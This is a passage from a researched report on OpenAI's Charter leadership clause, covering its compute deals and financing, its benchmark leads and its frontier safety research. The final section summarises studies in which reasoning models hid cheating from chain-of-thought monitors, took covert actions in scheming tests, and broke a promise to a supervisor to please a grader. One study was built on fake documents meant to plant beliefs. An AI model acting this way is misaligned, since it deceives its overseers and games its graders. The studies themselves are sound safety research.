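|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 API announcement, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brockman on ChatGPT, 2023 | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Planning for AGI and beyond", 2023 | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| "Our principles", 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
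| Posts on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No | No | A little | Yes |

None of the six statements cites the leadership clause, and only the API announcement clearly uses its reasoning. Altman's 2023 essay partly uses it, since he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, which is a reason to have such models but not to sell them. Learning is the most common justification. The six statements cover only a few of OpenAI's many launches, but they include its longest explanations.

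Competition, by contrast, comes up mainly in leaks and anonymous accounts. Executives who feared that a rival would upstage them wanted OpenAI to be ahead, but nobody reports that they connected this with influence over AGI. OpenAI's public boasts of being ahead are product advertising. For example, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls the model the most intelligent and aligned in the world. The Charter's promise to "strive to lead" in some areas before AGI arrives would have suited these launches better than the leadership clause, but OpenAI did not quote that promise in any of the six statements.

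## The trillion-dollar compute commitments

In 2017 OpenAI's founders estimated that they might need about $10 billion of hardware, according to Brockman in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025). By November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centres, chips and cloud services, for about 30 gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt would supply some 750,000 American homes. OpenAI's annual revenue was then about $13 billion.

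### The deals and how firm they are

In the table, "binding" means the companies signed a contract, although OpenAI may be able to exit it. A conditional deal depends on later steps, such as permits or successive purchases. A letter of intent records what the parties hope to agree on. Most of the 2025 terms come from Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist who compiled the suppliers' announcements in November of that year.

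| Date | Partner | What the companies announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion investment in OpenAI | Binding |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a venture with SoftBank and Oracle | Up to $500 billion for US data centres over four years | Statement of intent |
| March to September 2025 | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion of data-centre use through 2029 | Binding, partly cancellable |
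| September 2025 | Oracle | About $300 billion of cloud computing, mostly at $60 billion a year | Binding, exit terms unknown |
| September 2025 | Nvidia | Up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI, which deploys at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, with rights for OpenAI to buy about 10 per cent of AMD | Conditional |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, price undisclosed | Letter of intent (a term sheet) |
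| October 2025 | Microsoft Azure | $250 billion of cloud computing | Binding, exit terms unknown |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion of cloud computing over seven years | Binding, exit terms unknown |
| August 2026 | SB Energy | 20-year lease of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio | Conditional |

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the money OpenAI is obliged to spend. AIStockWire, a small market newsletter, counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion of that total. Anthropic had to describe its contracts in filings when it sold shares to the public, and AIStockWire used those filings to class $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable.

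### One deal followed round

Critics call some of these deals circular because the supplier finances its own customer. The clearest example is the Nvidia letter of intent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The hardware for a gigawatt costs about $35 billion by the industry benchmark that Tunguz uses. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would therefore buy up to $10 billion of OpenAI shares and later collect about $35 billion in sales.

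According to Newsio (2025), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that Nvidia's investment would get the projects running and that Nvidia would "get paid for all those chips" as OpenAI deployed them.

The financing is only partly circular, because OpenAI would still have to get the other $25 billion for each gigawatt, plus the cost of buildings and power, from customers, investors or lenders. If customers pay enough for AI, Nvidia will have helped OpenAI buy sooner. If they don't, Nvidia will lose both future sales and the value of its OpenAI shares, and its past sales will have made demand look stronger than it was. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson whom Goldman quotes, called such related-party transactions the unhealthy part of the AI business because they can artificially prop up valuations.

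AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy chips. AMD's share price rose 24 per cent on the day of the announcement, which made that right more valuable.

### Fifty billion dollars a gigawatt

In September 2025, OpenAI's planned sites with Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank totaled $850 billion and, Quartz reported, 17 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. By 2026, Nvidia was telling investors to expect $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

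Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in a post of 6 November 2025, which CIOL (2025) summarises. He expected OpenAI to spend it over the next eight years and to finish 2025 with revenue at an annual rate above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue.

That comparison makes the plan look worse than it was, because most of the payments fall late in the period and OpenAI expected to grow. Tunguz guessed that annual payments would rise from $6 billion in 2025 to $295 billion in 2030. His guess of $14 billion for 2026 was much too low. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for that year at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

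Published totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | September 2025 | Planned sites with Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| $1.15 trillion | November 2025 | Deals with seven suppliers, with several prices estimated |
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | All commitments over eight years, by Altman's count |
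| $600 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI's target for compute spending by 2030 |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 |
| $730.4 billion | November 2026 | Signed contracts at face value, without data-centre leases |

Some totals may also count the same money twice. Malay Mail (2025), carrying an AFP report, includes both the $300 billion Oracle contract and the $500 billion Stargate project in Altman's $1.4 trillion, but AIStockWire attributes the whole Oracle contract to Stargate. AIStockWire leaves out leases to avoid similar double counting, because a company that leases a data centre often resells the capacity as cloud computing.

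Estimated prices affect the total even more. The largest item in Tunguz's total, $350 billion for Broadcom, is 10 gigawatts multiplied by the benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt, and Tunguz warns that his estimates could be off by 30 to 50 per cent. He lists Nvidia at $100 billion, which is the amount Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, not what OpenAI would pay for Nvidia's hardware. If he had priced Nvidia's 10 gigawatts the same way as Broadcom's, his total would be $1.4 trillion. That matches Altman's figure, but it may be a coincidence, since Altman did not publish a breakdown.

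### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's leaders have explained these purchases more often than almost any other decision. In the statements discussed here, they never cite the leadership clause. They give four main reasons, and only one resembles it.

They appeal most often to unmet demand. In the November post, Altman called the risk of having too little computing power "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much. According to The Decoder, his evidence was that OpenAI was already holding back features and models for lack of capacity. Friar had spoken of a "massive compute crunch" in September. The shortage was real, but it doesn't show that customers would pay what the extra capacity costs, because OpenAI was selling some of its products at a loss. Altman had admitted in January 2025 that even the $200-a-month subscription lost money.

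A related reason for buying so much compute is to give everyone cheap access to AI. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, Altman suggested that access to AI might one day be a human right. He imagined that 10 gigawatts could let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and wrote that nobody wants to choose between them. He proposed a factory producing a gigawatt of new infrastructure every week. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and the plan is hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument for avoiding a compute overhang. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". In the April 2026 principles, Altman conceded that buying so much compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird", but still justified it by the goal of universal prosperity.

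OpenAI raises competition with China when it addresses the American government. In its infrastructure blueprint of September 2025, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States none. This is a reason for the United States to have more power stations and data centres, but not a reason for OpenAI, rather than Google or Microsoft, to be the company that uses them.

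Keeping research at the frontier is the reason for the deals that comes closest to the clause. Brockman told Goldman that the deals served "completing the mission", that the fundamental bet was that AGI is possible, and that there was "no bend in the scaling laws", the regular gains from larger models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that OpenAI was trying to build AGI or superintelligence and then deploy it so that it benefits people. Both men explained why OpenAI needs compute to build AGI, which is only half of the clause's reasoning by the three-way test, but neither argued that OpenAI has to build AGI to influence how it turns out.

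In August 2026, OpenAI ended an announcement mostly about jobs, water and electricity in Ohio by saying it expected a new campus to help it meet demand, pursue its mission and "maintain our lead" in frontier AI research (OpenAI, 2026). Like the Charter, this statement ties leadership to the mission, but it claims more than the Charter requires. OpenAI did not explain how the lead would serve the mission.

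### How much of the compute goes to research

The compute that serves users helps OpenAI stay at the research frontier only indirectly. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Training and other research therefore took about 70 per cent of this total.

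By 2025, research and development probably accounted for closer to half of OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for research and development compute that year. If the $50 billion budget for 2026 is triple the 2025 budget, the 2025 total was around $17 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for serving users. A second calculation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. At the same ratio, $13 billion of revenue over the whole year implies close to $9 billion of inference spending. Both calculations are rough, and there is no comparable estimate for 2026.

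In those five months, users paid for part of OpenAI's research and investors paid for the rest. After paying for inference, OpenAI had $2 billion of revenue left, before salaries and every other cost, while research compute was running at nearly $4 billion for the same period.

Of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI, under market pressure, had no time to scale up its newer training methods.

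This bears on how close to the front OpenAI needs to be. Epoch observes that if most of the cost is finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answers from the leader could reproduce the results for a fraction of the price. A laboratory that only wanted to study models similar to the best could then save most of the money by building them a little later.

### Objections, and OpenAI's answers

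Financial analysts doubted that OpenAI could find the money. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports HSBC's estimate that the company would still be unprofitable in 2030 and needed another $207 billion for its plans. Altman had already responded impatiently to such doubts on a podcast covered by Fortune (2025), saying he would love to see the sceptics bet against OpenAI's stock and "get burned on that". He conceded that revenue could fall short of forecasts if OpenAI failed to get enough compute. Nadella, whose company owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen.

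The most detailed challenge came from Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, in a letter to Altman on 28 January 2026. Warren (2026) calculated a gap of up to $300 billion:

- OpenAI projected $100 billion of revenue in 2028.
- Warren assumed $200 billion in each of the five years from 2029 to 2033.
- Together these make $1.1 trillion, against commitments of $1.4 trillion.

She left out revenue before 2028, which OpenAI expected to reach about $90 billion over 2026 and 2027, and assumed no growth after 2029. Both choices make the gap look larger. But she also assumed OpenAI could spend all its revenue on compute, though it was spending about $6 billion a year on staff shares alone. The real gap could be smaller or much larger, depending mainly on whether revenue in the 2030s resembles OpenAI's forecasts.

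Warren also complained about who would bear the loss. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, which kept the debt off OpenAI's books. In October 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and had suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers of equipment such as grid components. On 5 November Friar said that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", and said that other companies would carry on.

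Altman allowed one exception, loan guarantees for chip factories, which he presented as a matter of national supply chains. He also thought governments might build their own computing reserves. Warren replied that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not support for the whole industry, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal. His wording does leave that possibility open. She asked for answers by 13 February, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

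OpenAI responded to the broader charge of recklessness in an early 2026 blog post, analysed by Tom's Hardware, which said that the company commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals". Tom's Hardware suspected that the post was mainly meant to calm investors. Friar repeated the point on 31 July in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), writing that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" but to have the right capacity when demand is credible. If OpenAI can stop at each stage, the $1.4 trillion was closer to an upper limit than a firm commitment. That would lower the company's financial risk, but it would also make its announcements less impressive.

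### What became of the plans in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a smaller number, telling them to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Five months later, it used a figure of $856 billion in a confidential presentation for a computing deal, according to a Financial Times story cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that the February figure covered only compute while the July figure also included infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

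Averaged over five years, $856 billion is $171 billion a year, compared with $175 billion a year under the $1.4 trillion plan. By July, OpenAI's planned rate of spending had almost returned to its original level, after the February announcement had seemed to reduce it. Over the same months, its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction.

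Two of the most prominent plans of 2025 shrank or changed. Nvidia invested $30 billion in February 2026, alongside Amazon and SoftBank, instead of the $100 billion in the letter of intent. The Stargate venture stalled. OpenAI had wanted a larger part in designing its own data centres. But its data-centre chief left as the company turned from Stargate towards leasing, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026), an article on a minor trade site.

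The Ohio agreement of 17 August fits that description. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The campus will have about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, of which the first 0.8 should arrive in 2028. The 10 gigawatts in headlines about the lease refers to new power supply, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI pays only as SB Energy completes each part, and the later parts depend on permits, financing and new gas-fired power stations.

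Nvidia is also helping its customer here, this time as a guarantor that will cover up to $105 billion of certain payments and losses if OpenAI defaults. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, and that its shares fell about 4.5 per cent during the day when that figure leaked. In return, according to DataCenterNews, Nvidia would receive revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips on the site. If OpenAI meets its obligations, Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee, and one generation of chips brings in more than the $105 billion maximum. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the charge of circular financing and says the company is securing long-lived sites for its systems.

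OpenAI kept buying compute in the autumn. According to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026), the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years. Oracle announced the same month that it had raised all the money it needed for the current stage of its construction for OpenAI (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026). The funding eases one of Warren's worries about the partners.

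By then demand, the reason OpenAI had relied on most, was in doubt. Brockman had told Goldman that ten times more compute would bring in nearly ten times more revenue. For about a year he was roughly right, as OpenAI tripled its compute budget and its annual revenue rate rose from $20 billion to $50 billion. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and some 20 per cent below the company's plan. OpenAI does not blame a shortage of compute. The Wall Street Journal's sources attribute the stagnation partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and customers had good alternatives from Anthropic and Google.

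OpenAI replied that its business revenue rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising sales were growing fast. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, nearly three times the $45 billion it expects to burn this year, so it is in no immediate danger. But it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its valuation. It plans to go public in 2027, and will then probably have to disclose, as Anthropic did, which of its compute contracts it can cancel.

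## How large OpenAI's lead has been

OpenAI raised and spent this money partly to keep its models ahead of its rivals', so any influence it gained depends on how far ahead they were. A lead is how long a rival takes to match the capability of a developer's best model.

The size of the lead matters for safety because it limits how long a developer can test a model without falling behind. A laboratory six months ahead can test a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and still release first, but a laboratory two months ahead that did the same would release four months after its rival. Influence may depend less on the size of the lead, since a laboratory just behind the leader can keep some influence.

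### Ways to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure OpenAI's lead is to choose a fixed set of tests and count the months until another company's model matches OpenAI's scores. But models eventually get nearly everything right on a given test, and after that it can't be used to rank them. Developers can also tune their models to public tests.

Composite indices reduce both problems by combining many tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks to put models on one scale. The current version of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Private questions or held-out answers account for 60 per cent of the index.

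Compute is a worse measure of OpenAI's lead because developers differ in how well they use it. Epoch estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. GPT-5 still scores higher.

All these methods miss unreleased models. A company can be well ahead while its public models look ordinary, or can appear to lead only because a rival has not released a better model.

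### Measuring GPT-5's lead

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch's index. Grok 4, released a month earlier, scores 147.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scores 146.9. The first model from another company to score at least as high as GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November with a score of 153.4. By this measure, GPT-5's lead lasted 103 days.

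Epoch itself puts the lead at 61 days because it stops counting when any newer model takes first place, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro did so on 7 October. That is a sensible way to track the best model, but it understates how long competitors took to catch up.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5 is 147.3 to 156.3, and its range for Grok 4 is 144.7 to 153.7. These ranges overlap, so Grok 4 could have been as good as GPT-5, in which case OpenAI had no lead.

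The table applies the same method to other OpenAI models that led Epoch's index when they came out.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 352 days |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 98 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
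| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None by mid-June, but Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points on 9 June | At least 47 days |

A six-month test like GPT-4's would have used up any of the completed leads after GPT-4's own.

Changes to an index can alter the gap it shows between models even when the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12.

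How much computing a model may use per question can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new tests at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. At their highest settings, it and GPT-6 Astra scored one point apart. A small lead on such an index may partly reflect how much computing a company lets its model use.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-R1

Of OpenAI's leads, GPT-3's is the hardest to measure. OpenAI described the model in May 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size and ability, in August 2021. That December, DeepMind announced Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on most of the tasks they had in common. Judging by these announcements, OpenAI was more than a year ahead. But DeepMind had trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and kept it private for a year, so it had a model that matched GPT-3 about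 seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Epoch doesn't publish scores for models from before 2023, but based on provisional scores that it calls highly uncertain, it doubts that any model of that period led for long.

GPT-4's lead is much better documented. Epoch's index puts it at 352 days, ending with Claude 3 Opus, and no model since has held first place for even a third as long. From Claude 3 Opus through June 2026, 17 models led the index, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. By Google's own figures, Gemini Ultra had passed GPT-4 on most benchmarks when Google announced it in December 2023. That would shorten GPT-4's lead to nearly nine months, still longer than any later lead.

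OpenAI then lost first place on Epoch's index to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held it for 84 days in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series on 12 September. OpenAI had trained them to reason at length before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. Counting o1-mini and the full o1 together, OpenAI led the index for 194 days.

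The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after that September launch. DeepSeek reported results close to the full o1's on mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released the full o1 in December, so by that comparison its lead was less than seven weeks.

DeepSeek does less well on Epoch's broader index. Even an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.0, slightly below o1's 142.7, though the difference is well within the margin of error. R1 had matched o1's new reasoning ability, but had not clearly matched o1 overall. Matching the reasoning may matter more for influence, since OpenAI could no longer decide who had access to reasoning models.

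### The position in December 2026

OpenAI entered the second half of 2026 roughly level with Anthropic. In June, Epoch ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro very slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis' index had Fable 5 first by four points. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut that lead to one point in July. By then six laboratories had a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June.

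In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. Astra led by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. When Lee separated the score by field, Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. OpenAI's claim in its advertising that Astra was the world's most intelligent model was therefore defensible overall, but wrong for software engineering, the field in which AI companies do much of their own work.

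The lead changed hands again in the autumn. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's new model took first place a day later with 59, although Google had so far offered it only to selected users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI and Google then released new models too.

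| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | About 62 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 3 |

The first score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the third from its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's score is 62 because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had 57.

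Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields they consider most valuable for frontier models, including chip design, biology and law, but they call it bad at software engineering. OpenAI also makes most of the models that no competitor beats on both score and cost. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the index, about four times as much as Gemini 4 Neon.

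OpenAI is further behind on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the work good enough for a paying client. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. In July, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The comparison favoured Anthropic, because Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project and GPT-5.5 only $50. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week later, so those figures compare Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's previous one.

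A model that scores twice as high as another may be only a few months ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 21 per cent against Fable 5's 16.1 per cent, and OpenAI released Astra 86 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the test conditions were similar enough, OpenAI was less than three months behind Anthropic's June model.

High scores on these indices do not mean a model can replace staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

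OpenAI's unreleased models may be stronger than this ranking suggests. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. Anthropic also has strong internal models, one of which produced the proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams used in October to refute two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. These proofs are strong evidence of what each laboratory can do in private, but they don't show which laboratory is ahead, because each company chooses which problems to attempt and when to publish.

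### How far behind the open-weight models are

The time open-weight models take to catch up shows how long the leading companies keep a capability to themselves. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, finds that the first open model to match GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was DeepSeek V3 that December. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026. In cybersecurity, they trailed by six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

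Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. Either way, OpenAI and its closest competitors have less than a year before anyone with enough hardware can run a comparable open model without their permission.

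### Which readings OpenAI has met

If "on the cutting edge" means first, OpenAI clearly met that standard with GPT-4, from March 2023 until about the start of 2024, and probably with GPT-3 for some months after May 2020. It was often first again between September 2024 and June 2026, but by at most about three months. In December 2026, it is second on Artificial Analysis's index, in the top two on Epoch's and first on GDPx.

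OpenAI has remained among the leaders since GPT-3, even when it was not first, which is enough to meet the Charter's wording.

OpenAI has always been close enough to the frontier to study models like the best ones, but so have many others. An organisation that needs only this can now download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and examine its internal workings, without training a frontier model. In 2018, when OpenAI wrote its Charter, nobody could count on having that option. The case for building frontier models to do safety research is therefore weaker now than it was then, unless the most important problems appear only in the newest models.

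## What frontier status has bought for safety research

OpenAI's record of safety research is long enough to check how much of it needed frontier models. In a 2023 essay, OpenAI credited its best safety work to its most capable models, but also wrote that the "ratio of safety progress to capability progress" had to increase. There is no agreed way to measure that ratio, but it is a useful idea because a laboratory that builds a stronger model for safety research also advances capabilities.

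Being at the frontier could give OpenAI's safety researchers the strongest models to study, more compute and staff than a university could fund, and a say in what the company builds. Of these benefits, access to models has produced the most results.

### Access to the strongest models

OpenAI's most influential safety technique, learning from human preferences, began without a language model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They asked people which of two short clips of a program's behaviour was better, and trained the program to do more of what people preferred. People judged less than 1 per cent of the programs' behaviour, and some complex new behaviours took about an hour of human time to teach. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, and OpenAI was then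 far behind Google in hardware. A good university group could probably have done the same work.

By 2022 OpenAI was using the technique to make GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the resulting InstructGPT models and reported that people preferred the largest one's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. People also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so a large part of the benefit did not depend on size. A smaller laboratory could have trained the small version. But OpenAI could test its models on requests people had sent through its API, while a laboratory without customers would have had to guess what people wanted.

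Other methods do depend on model size, as Anthropic argued in 2023. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The smallest model succeeded 1 per cent of the time, one with 6.7 billion parameters about 9 per cent, and the largest 38.5 per cent. A researcher with only small models would have concluded that the idea didn't work. Yet the researchers were outside OpenAI and used its models through the API, so they needed somebody to build GPT-3 and sell access to it, but didn't have to build it themselves.

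OpenAI made better use of its lead in December 2023. People will struggle to check the work of an AI much smarter than they are, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied a similar problem in which a weak model supervises a strong one. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as good as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor but fell far short of its full ability. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers.

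Hardly anyone else had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so a trailing laboratory would have had to run the experiment with a smaller gap between supervisor and student. It could still have learned a lot, because the method works with any two models of unequal ability.

### Studying models that reason about their tests

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating on programming tasks. This caught far more cheating than monitoring actions alone, and GPT-4o could do it for a reasoning model stronger than itself. When the researchers penalised the reasoning model for thoughts about cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without revealing this in its chain of thought.

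The monitor therefore did not have to be a frontier model, but the researchers needed a reasoning model that they could train and whose full chain of thought they could read. OpenAI hid its models' chains of thought from customers, so most outsiders could not do this kind of research until DeepSeek published R1, with its reasoning visible, in January 2025.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation that builds no frontier models, worked with OpenAI to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would reject. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to consult written rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, though part of the improvement may have come from the model noticing that it was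 being tested. Apollo could design such tests as an outside organisation, but it needed OpenAI to retrain o3.

The two organisations then asked whether training itself teaches models to please whatever scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves exactly like a well-meaning model whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader and its developers wanted different things:

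1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A version of o3 from early in training broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

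The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 altered copies of each of four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and even fictional European laws. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This is strong evidence about o3, but it comes from one training run without safety training and mostly from short tasks.

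Outsiders could have done part of this study. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and found that versions trained to cheat on programming tests followed the grader more than the originals did. But their main result needed snapshots of o3 taken during training, which OpenAI does not sell. By the time of the study, o3 was more than a year old and several generations behind OpenAI's best model. A laboratory a year behind the frontier would have had suitable snapshots of its own, so OpenAI did not have to be in the lead to contribute what it did, which was to give an outside group access to snapshots from its training.

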